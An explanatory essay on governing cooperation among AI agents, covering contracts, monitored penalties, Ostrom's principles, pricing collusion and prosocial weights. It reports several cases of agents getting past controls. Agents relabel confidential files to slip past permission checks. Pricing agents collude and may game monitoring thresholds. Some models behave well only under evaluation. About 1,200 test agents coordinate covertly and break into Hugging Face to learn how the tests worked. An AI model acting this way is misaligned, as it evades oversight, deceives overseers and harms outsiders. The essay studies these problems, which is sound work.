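Reputation did badly partly because the models misread one another. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a newcomer with no record, and giving them more history made things worse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models needed a shared standard for judging a record. He also warns that the study compared particular versions of each tool, so an improved reputation system might do much better.

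To choose a contract or a mediator, each agent proposed one and the group voted. One well-designed proposal was usually enough to get everyone to cooperate, but the gains were not always equal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114%, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored 56%. Contracts can move points between players, and Claude was sometimes too generous.

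These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of two or three agents in a game that collects every penalty automatically. A website with a million visitors is much harder to govern, because somebody has to notice each violation, identify the offender and collect the penalty.

### Monitored rules and penalties

Pierucci and colleagues propose a public list of rules for agents, software that monitors what the agents do, and software that imposes penalties and logs them. They borrow a grammar of rules that Ostrom wrote with the political scientist Sue Crawford. In that grammar, a rule includes an "or else", meaning a penalty for breaking it, which both norms and instructions in an agent's prompt lack.

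For a penalty to deter a self-interested agent, it has to satisfy

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to the penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from the violation. A herder who secretly breaks an agreement to keep 5.5 animals can earn about 612 extra in a season. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty has to be at least 2,450, about eight times what an honest herder earns in a season. The fines in Valencia could be tiny because a water thief also had to face his neighbours. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have a reliable equivalent of shame, so formal penalties would have to do all the work.

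Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this scheme in a second paper, *Institutional AI*. Two AI sellers repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce. Sellers can raise prices by producing less, so the researchers wanted the rules to break up cooperation rather than support it. The sellers could collude by each leaving one of the goods to the other. Software looked for signs of this and issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit. As a last resort, it shut a seller out of the market for several rounds. Sellers could also earn back good standing.

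Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% of runs with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and 5.6% of runs with monitoring and penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, using small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the written ban than without it.

This is strong evidence that penalties changed what the sellers did, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The software punished sellers for two of the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so the sellers may have learned to keep those numbers down while still charging high prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The threat of punishment alone also wasn't enough, since the software issued 427 fines over the 90 runs.

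Written instructions worked much better in a study called *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026). An agent had to complete a task using a confidential file. It could often earn more by sending the file to a specialist at another organisation, but it needed permission to do so. The study tested each set of rules in 384 attempts at the task.

| Rules | Attempts in which the file left without permission |
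| --- | --- |
| None | 46 |
| Brief instruction | 27 |
| Detailed instruction | 0 |
| Software that checked the file's current label | 22 |
| Software that checked the original permission | 0 |

In all 22 failures in the fourth row, the agent changed the file's format or label, which made the file look unrestricted, and the software let it through. A version of the software that checked the original permission prevented this. It blocked forbidden transfers in 51 attempts, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the task safely.

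The two studies probably had different results for instructions because the agents faced different temptations. A ban on sending a particular file is easy to understand and follow, but a ban on collusion is vaguer, and a seller that obeys it may lose money for as long as the market lasts.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of the GovSim fishery voted on rules that the software then enforced. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups in which all five survived rose by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep all five alive.

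*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes another, broader proposal that is mostly untested. Its seven principles include clear lines of authority that agents can challenge, independent judgements, and human control over a group's goals. To address the shortage of reviewers for scientific papers, for example, anyone whose agents submit papers would have to earn credits by having those agents review other papers, so whoever adds to the workload also helps to clear it. Törnberg warns that agents might write superficial reviews to collect credits, and suggests reviewing the reviews. He runs a small experimental journal for AI agents along these lines, but has not yet shown that it works better than a conventional one.

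Existing networks of agents have few such rules. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) studied the agents that people run with the free software OpenClaw. More than 770,000 of these agents have accounts on Moltbook, a social network. Ruan looked for 64 functions that a society's institutions might perform and found at most 19% of them. That figure depends on his checklist, which comes from a mid-twentieth-century theory of society. More basically, he found that developers have built ways for agents to find and pay one another, but almost nothing to govern them.

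### Ostrom's principles when users can copy their agents

Törnberg points out that users can make a hundred copies of an AI agent or bring it back under a new name after a fine. The villagers Ostrom studied could do neither, so several of her eight principles are weaker when applied to AI agents.

| Ostrom's principle | A version for AI agents | If agents are anonymous, copied or replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
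| Clear boundaries | Only registered agents may use the resource | Fails unless each registration leads to a person or company |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with burdens in line with benefits | Limits that tighten when a server is busy, and higher fees for heavy use | Fees for each request still work, but equal shares for each agent fail |
| Users help to change the rules | Agents or their owners vote | Fails if each agent has a vote, because copies can outvote everyone |
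| Monitors who answer to users | Public logs that any user can check | Still shows total use, but not who is responsible |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | A warning, slower access, a fine, then a ban | Fails, because a replacement starts with a clean record |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A fast appeal to a person or another agent | Works only if somebody is still there to answer a complaint |
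| Outside authorities let users make rules | The law recognises the rules of a website or cooperative | Still works |
| Smaller groups within bigger ones | A website's rules operate within an industry's or a country's | Still works, but a ban has to follow the owner from site to site |

A limit on each agent can fail if agents can register more than one identity. If each of ten herders may keep 5.5 animals, the pasture carries the ideal 55. But if every herder registers a second identity, each may keep 11, which is more than the 10 they would choose with no limit, so the rule has no effect.

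*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar way to escape penalties. A developer whose "Model A" is banned could change 1% of it and release it as "Model A.1". There is no agreement on how different a model must be to count as a new one. Törnberg proposes holding the people or organisations that run agents responsible and keeping records of what each agent did. The villagers' methods could then be applied to someone with a lasting identity, but people would lose the freedom to use a service anonymously. Determined offenders can also hide, as the crawlers on git.kernel.org do behind millions of home internet connections.

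Some penalties are still useful when nobody can identify an agent's owner. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for databases that agents maintain together, points out that an agent with no memory can't learn from punishment. Slowing its access still limits the damage it can do. The proposal also restricts newcomers' influence, so creating many new agents achieves little. A website could also require a deposit for each new agent, which the owner would lose if the agent broke the rules.

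Mediators and contracts, the two tools that did best in CoopEval, also depend least on lasting identities. A mediator only has to identify the agents that have accepted it this time, and a contract can take its penalty from a deposit. Repeated play and reputation are useless against an agent that can take a new identity after every offence.

Researchers have tested monitoring, rising penalties and voting on rules with AI agents, but only in small groups whose members couldn't copy themselves or leave. They have not shown that any of these would work on an open network. Ostrom drew her list from places where families stayed for generations, so it is weak evidence about users who can disappear in a second.

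### When agents cooperate at other people's expense

A contract that saves the pasture would create a cartel if the ten herders were sellers, and the agents that signed it would gain just as much in both cases. A high cooperation score therefore doesn't prove that a tool is doing good, and Tewolde wants future tests to measure who benefits and who loses.

Pricing software can raise prices without any contract. In simulations, simple learning programs that know only their own past profits often settle on prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competing firms. Profit margins rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers. Large groups struggle to protect a fishery for much the same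 reason, but in a market, sellers' failure to cooperate benefits customers.

Language models that set prices can also learn to charge more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues, who found that small changes in the wording of a model's instructions affected how far prices rose. A company could therefore encourage collusion without mentioning or intending it.

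Competition law is poorly prepared for this because it generally requires an agreement between sellers, and two programs may learn to avoid undercutting each other without ever making one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses whether regulators should instead restrict which pricing programs companies may use, since some learning programs lead to competitive prices and others tend not to. Such a restriction would be easier to apply to a simple program than to a language model, which can follow many strategies.

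Regulators already have ways to break up human cartels, and Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting them to AI agents. One is to spare the first member that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. A marketplace could likewise waive the penalty for the first agent to report a scheme, which would give each member a reason to betray the others. Another is to hide information. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because the announcements helped them coordinate.

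This is the opposite of good advice for a commons. Irrigators in Valencia kept their agreement partly because each could see how much water the others took, but sellers can use the same openness to check that nobody is cutting prices. Whoever designs a public log for AI agents therefore has to work out how the agents' restraint affects people outside the group. If it helps them, or at least doesn't hurt them, openness is useful. If it means higher prices, it is better to let the agents see less and give the full log only to a regulator.

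Agents can also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Each was supposed to work alone, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and more cooperation would have made the incident worse.

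### Who writes the rules, and who can ignore them

Whoever runs the service is the obvious candidate to write the rules. A manager who pays for an overloaded website's servers has good reason to set a sensible limit. But a marketplace operator that charges a percentage of sales may have little reason to stop a cartel. If the ten herders were companies, a cartel would triple the total value of their sales, which would also triple the operator's commission.

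Törnberg warns that a system that gives more authority to agents with good records can let a few of them entrench their power. He wants independent appeals and continued human control over the goals and the acceptable risks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that as long as people bear the consequences, they should have a say in the values behind these institutions, even if AI could eventually run them. Neither proposal settles which people should decide when, for example, a website's visitors and its owner want different limits.

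Agents that stay outside an agreement are a more immediate problem. As with the herders who shared one AI model, a contract among only some of a resource's users can leave its members worse off unless it also keeps outsiders away from the resource or penalizes them for not joining. The ozone treaty, for example, banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. A company that sells access to its data can similarly refuse service to agents that reject its rules. But a free public website can't easily turn away unregistered agents without also turning away people.

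Rules also have gaps that nobody notices until an agent finds them. The agents that relabelled confidential files had no instructions to look for a loophole. If a website allows each owner 100 page requests an hour, agents might switch to its search function, where one request can take as much work as loading 50 pages. The manager can add a rule about searches, but probably only after the site has slowed down, and each new rule makes the site harder for honest users to use. Better monitoring would shorten the delay but would not remove the problem entirely. A mathematical proof shows that when contracts can't distinguish every situation that matters, no realistic set of rules can eliminate all the loss.

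## The case for AI that gives weight to other people

Where the rules have a gap, the outcome depends on what the agents want. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a proof about incomplete contracts that developers must build agents that care about others even when no rule requires it. In the paper's example, two companies have AI agents develop software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but it can't stop careless work if nobody can see how much effort an agent makes. An agent that also cared about the other company would still do the work properly.

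### What a prosocial weight does

Let u_i be the payoff of agent i or its user, and let W be the total payoff of everyone in the group, including agent i. A selfish agent maximises u_i. An agent with prosocial weight λ maximises

u_i + λW.

If λ is 1, the agent's own payoff counts twice, because it is also part of W, and everyone else's counts once.

In the herder model, one more animal changes herder i's income by K − G − g_i and the group's total by K − 2G. A herder with weight λ therefore adds animals until

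K − G − g_i + λ(K − 2G) = 0.

If all n herders have the same λ, this gives

G = n(1 + λ)K/(1 + n + 2nλ).

For K = 110 and ten herders, the results are:

| λ of every herder | Animals in all | Each herder earns | Share of the best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 158 | 52% |
| 1 | 71 | 277 | 92% |
| 10 | 57 | 302 | 99.8% |

A shared disposition also works in large groups, where the threat of ending cooperation does not. A hundred selfish herders keep 4% of the pasture's best value, while a hundred with λ = 1 keep 89%, because each counts the losses of all the others and those losses add up.

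*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates the smallest λ that makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium. This λ is 1 in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game that doubles contributions and splits them equally, it is 0.5 for four players and approaches 1 as the group grows. For the commons it is infinite, because at the best herd size, a tiny increase does the group almost no harm and still benefits the herder who makes it. Herders with any finite λ therefore keep slightly too many animals.

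These results assume that all herders have the same λ. If nine are selfish and one has λ = 1, the prosocial herder keeps no animals and earns nothing, while each of the other nine keeps 11 animals and earns 121, up from 100. A first animal would earn the prosocial herder only 11 and reduce the group's total earnings by 88, so a herder with any λ above an eighth would keep none. Even a λ of 0.1 would cut the herder's income from 100 to 21 if the other nine were selfish.

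| Herders with λ = 1 | Each of them earns | Each selfish herder earns | Total worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 121 | 1,089 |
| 5 | 0 | 336 | 1,681 |
| 8 | 0 | 1,344 | 2,689 |
| 9 | 144 | 1,439 | 2,734 |
| 10 | 277 | – | 2,770 |

As with the herders who shared one AI model, the prosocial herders gain nothing themselves until there are nine of them.

### What the theorem on incomplete contracts proves

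A contract can depend only on things that its writers can describe and somebody can check. Huang and colleagues represent this by sorting the possible states of the world into cells. A rule has to treat all the states in a cell alike, even if the best action differs between them.

The next assumption is that, whatever rule the designer chooses, there is some chance of a state in which no efficient outcome (one with the highest possible total) is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem is that, under this assumption, every rule leaves an average loss greater than zero.

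The proof is short. In the states that the assumption describes, self-interested agents reach an inefficient equilibrium, so their total falls short of the best possible. In every other state, they can at most match the best total, so their average loss is positive. The theorem is therefore little more than a restatement of its assumption, and the argument depends on how often the assumption holds and how much the agents lose when it does.

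Huang and colleagues describe two cases in which the assumption holds. In one, the available evidence looks the same whether or not an agent has cheated, so penalties can't depend on whether it cheated. In the other, the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. For example, a maximum fine of 500 won't deter a herder who can make an extra 612 by breaking an agreement. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

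The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that contracts can often avoid the problem. If people can foresee how much they stand to gain or lose, they can write a contract about those amounts without describing the events behind them. But they also have to commit not to renegotiate later, and other economists doubt that they can. The first version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* said that "no realistic mechanism" can remove the loss. The conference version changed this to the slightly more cautious "no common mechanism".

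The minimum loss the paper guarantees is greater than zero, but it can still be tiny. It equals the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from any inefficient choice. If those are 1% and 1 point, the guaranteed loss is 0.01 points.

Crude rules can also work very well. Suppose K is 100 in dry years and 120 in wet years. The herders can see which kind of year it is, but the regulator has to set one tax for both. With a tax of 49.5 per animal, ten selfish herders together keep 46 animals in dry years, when 50 would be best, and 64 in wet years, when 60 would be best. The pasture still produces more than 99% of its best possible value in both kinds of year. Ten untaxed herders with λ = 1 would produce 92%. So gaps in the rules are a strong argument for prosocial agents only when the gaps are large, as they may be when nobody can observe effort.

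### What happened when agents were told to care

Huang and colleagues tested hidden effort with five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Pairs of agents played 27,000 one-off games, either prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts. The agents negotiated their own contracts, which software enforced in some games. In half of the games, each agent also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could mention.

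The table shows how often agents reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | Not told what to care about | Told to maximise the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

The 39% is a share of games, not of the possible payoff. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts. When no effort was hidden, the gap in how often the two types reached the best outcome shrank to 16 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

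Selfish agents didn't have to lose so much when effort was hidden. In one game that follows the paper's payoff rules, two cooperating agents get 10 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, it gets 7 and the slacker gets 12. If a contract forces both to cooperate, it is stable for one to work hard while the other slacks, and their total is 19 instead of 20. Much of the measured loss therefore probably came from weak contracts and poor coordination. Under enforced contracts, selfish agents chose to cooperate only 82% of the time, although a contract could have forced them to cooperate every time.

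The middle column of the table also weakens the case for building a strong concern for others into AI. Agents with no instruction to be selfish or prosocial usually reached the best outcome once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one.

The other experiment ran the GovSim fishery 900 times, with zero to five prosocial agents in each group of five. All-prosocial groups caught about 120 tons more than all-selfish groups, and their fish stock lasted about four months longer. Sustainable fishing would yield 600 tons over the full year if the fish stock doubled every month.

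In that steady version of the lake, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons because the agents wrote limits that were too strict. One group allowed each member only 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered. When a contract was clearly wasteful, agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. A person who knew the lake could support 10 tons each would have written a better rule, so the experiment doesn't show that prosocial agents outperform good rules.

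Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from games without contracts or instructions about what to care about. Four of the five models had a λ close to zero. GPT-4o, the oldest and the only non-reasoning model, had a λ of at least 4.1. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning models often give less in one-off games. However, these estimates measure behaviour in simple games with stated payoffs, and the same models cooperated far more once they had an agreement.

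The prosocial agents were instructed to be prosocial. Under the fishery prompt, an agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would get a reward of 50. This removes the conflict between the agent and the group, so the result mostly shows that models can follow an instruction and work out what it requires. That is useful to know because agents with a common goal can still fail to coordinate. But the experiments didn't test a moderate weight such as λ = 1, or an assistant whose training conflicts with what its user wants.

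Prosocial agents can also misjudge how much to harvest. In one set of five runs, prosocial GPT-4o agents kept the lake's fish from running out every time, but in three of them they caught only about one ton each per month. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that agents set up to be altruistic sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

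### Agents trained for a world that doesn't react

In a related argument, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises training agents as if the world were a fixed source of feedback. They imagine three competing booking assistants that behave as their developers trained them to, reserving more restaurant tables than their users need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are listed as fully booked.

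In the herder model, suppose a developer trains an assistant on records from a well-run pasture where each of ten herders keeps 5.5 animals. If the other nine never change, a herder does best by cheating and keeping about 30, so an assistant that did this would do very well in any test based on those records. But if all ten herders use it, they put about 302 animals on a pasture where animals become worthless at 110.

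Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation "self-undermining", because the more an agent exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change how they behave. They want developers to test agents against people and programs that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but they make a good case that a high score against fixed opponents is weak evidence of how an agent will do in a world it shares with others.

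A selfish agent that expected others to react would also avoid the 302 animals, so agents may not need a large λ. Trivedi and colleagues object to any system that imposes its own solution, however well it predicts people's responses, because people need to be able to contest decisions that affect them. They also point out that every objective favours some values over others, a criticism that applies equally to an agent that maximises W and one that maximises its user's profit.

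### Protecting prosocial agents from selfish ones

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group and even cause it to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code and cooperate only with those that have a prosocial weight.

Suppose each assistant in the herder model uses λ = 1 only after verifying that the other nine do too, and otherwise acts selfishly. If a herder switches to a selfish assistant, their income then falls from 277 to 100 instead of rising to 1,439. This turns the problem into a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as everyone else cooperates. But one stubborn herder can now end cooperation for everybody. The other nine could tolerate one selfish herder, since they would still earn 144 each rather than 100, but then everyone would want to be that herder.

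Verifying an AI model's disposition is also much harder than reading a line of code. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its motives from them. In the experiments, the prosocial weight was a sentence in the prompt, which an owner could easily show to other agents and then delete. Testing behaviour can mislead too. Trivedi and colleagues note that some models have acted cooperatively during evaluation while pursuing other goals elsewhere. A company that runs many assistants could vouch for the model and instructions each one uses, but everyone else would have to trust the company.

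### Would people keep using a prosocial assistant?

People may approve of prosocial machines mainly when other people use them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about self-driving cars that might have to choose between killing their passenger and killing pedestrians. In one survey, 76% said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy the car, out of 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them.

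Regulation didn't solve the problem. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a rule requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. An assistant that loads fewer web pages burdens its user much less than a car that might kill them, so people may object less. But a user who could earn 1,439 instead of 277 would have a strong reason to switch.

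Competition might also remove a disposition unintentionally. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had groups of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems. The agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. In one market, they earned money for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for each piece of text they produced. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds, although the market never penalised correct answers. Working through a problem takes more text, so selection for cheap answers also selected for wrong ones. In a market that fined agents for mistakes, accuracy rose to 94%.

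If considering other people takes extra computation, a market for cheap assistants might select against it in the same way. This worry is more specific than Hardin's claim that conscience eliminates itself, and so is its remedy, which is to make neglecting others expensive. However, the experiment changed only prompts, and accuracy depends unusually strongly on answer length in arithmetic. Concern for others that developers train into a model might be more durable.

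Real users also don't always choose whatever earns them most, though Willis and colleagues' simulated users tended to. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed, but also work in which delegation led to more selfishness and cheating. Developers could make a modest prosocial weight the default. Many users would probably leave it alone if they gave up little by doing so, but on a crowded pasture they would give up a lot.

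### When altruism makes things worse

Concern for others can even keep a group stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose two delivery vans each cross a river by one of two bridges. A crossing takes 20 minutes if a van has the bridge to itself and 40 minutes if both vans use it. The vans are using different bridges, but each is on the one less convenient for it, which adds a 30-minute detour, so each trip takes 50 minutes.

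If the first van switches bridges, it avoids the detour but has to share the other van's bridge. Its trip falls from 50 minutes to 40, while the other van's rises from 50 to 70. A selfish driver switches. The second driver then moves to the bridge the first has left, and both trips take 20 minutes. But a driver with a λ above 1 doesn't switch, because switching alone would raise the total from 100 minutes to 110. The second driver reasons the same way, and both trips continue to take 50 minutes.

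This is a congestion game, in which people choose among resources that get slower with use. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) discusses a result from 2010 for games where delays rise in proportion to use. The total delay in the worst equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the minimum if everyone is selfish, and up to 3 times if everyone is completely altruistic. Altruists reject some changes that would hurt others at first, so more bad arrangements are stable. But the paper's bound for the best equilibrium improves with altruism.

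Altruism is more helpful when each user is a negligible part of the traffic. If all users are equally altruistic, the worst case improves steadily as their altruism increases, and with complete altruism it reaches the minimum delay. But mixing altruistic and selfish users can still increase delay. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies networks in which some traffic is completely altruistic and the rest is selfish. The possible harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and it disappears as their share approaches zero or one. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, work out when altruists are certain to reduce congestion in such a mixture.

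Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. They also prove that giving everyone the same λ cannot destabilise an efficient outcome that is already an equilibrium. Both vans taking the convenient bridge is still an equilibrium for altruistic drivers. Their difficulty is to reach that outcome, which they could do by agreeing to change at the same time. But assistants that choose roads or servers for their users will often face congestion, so developers can't assume that more concern for others always helps.

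### Whose welfare counts, and who decides

Somebody has to decide who belongs to the group whose total the agent maximises. In the fishery experiment, the group was the five agents that fished. It didn't include people who buy fish, and sellers that cared only about one another's profits would collude against their customers. An agent that also counted the customers would avoid this, but it would have to estimate its effects on people it never deals with.

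A total also doesn't show how it is divided among people. An agent that cared only about W would take 100 from a poor herder to give 101 to a rich one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a total can be unfair. The issue didn't arise in their experiments, because the outcome with the highest total was also the fairest. Real disputes over a scarce resource are often about who should get it, and a larger λ doesn't help settle them.

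Small harms to many people are also hard to weigh. Suppose an action would save a user £50 and cost each of a million strangers a penny, or £10,000 in total. With a weight λ of only 0.01 on strangers' losses, the harm counts as £100 and the assistant decides against the action. A prosocial weight can thus prevent a tragedy of the commons that no single user would notice. But if the assistant has overestimated the harm, and the true figure is a hundredth of a penny each, the harm should count as only £1, and the assistant has cost its user £50 by mistake. An assistant can rarely estimate such tiny harms accurately, and its copies would repeat the mistake.

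The user may also disagree with the assistant without having made any mistake. Someone who asks for help with a herd probably doesn't expect an assistant to conclude that they should keep no animals. Developers could have the assistant give weight to other people only in choices the user hasn't specified, such as the number of page requests, and ask before any larger sacrifice. This keeps the user in charge, but it means the assistant protects a shared resource only when its user doesn't mind.
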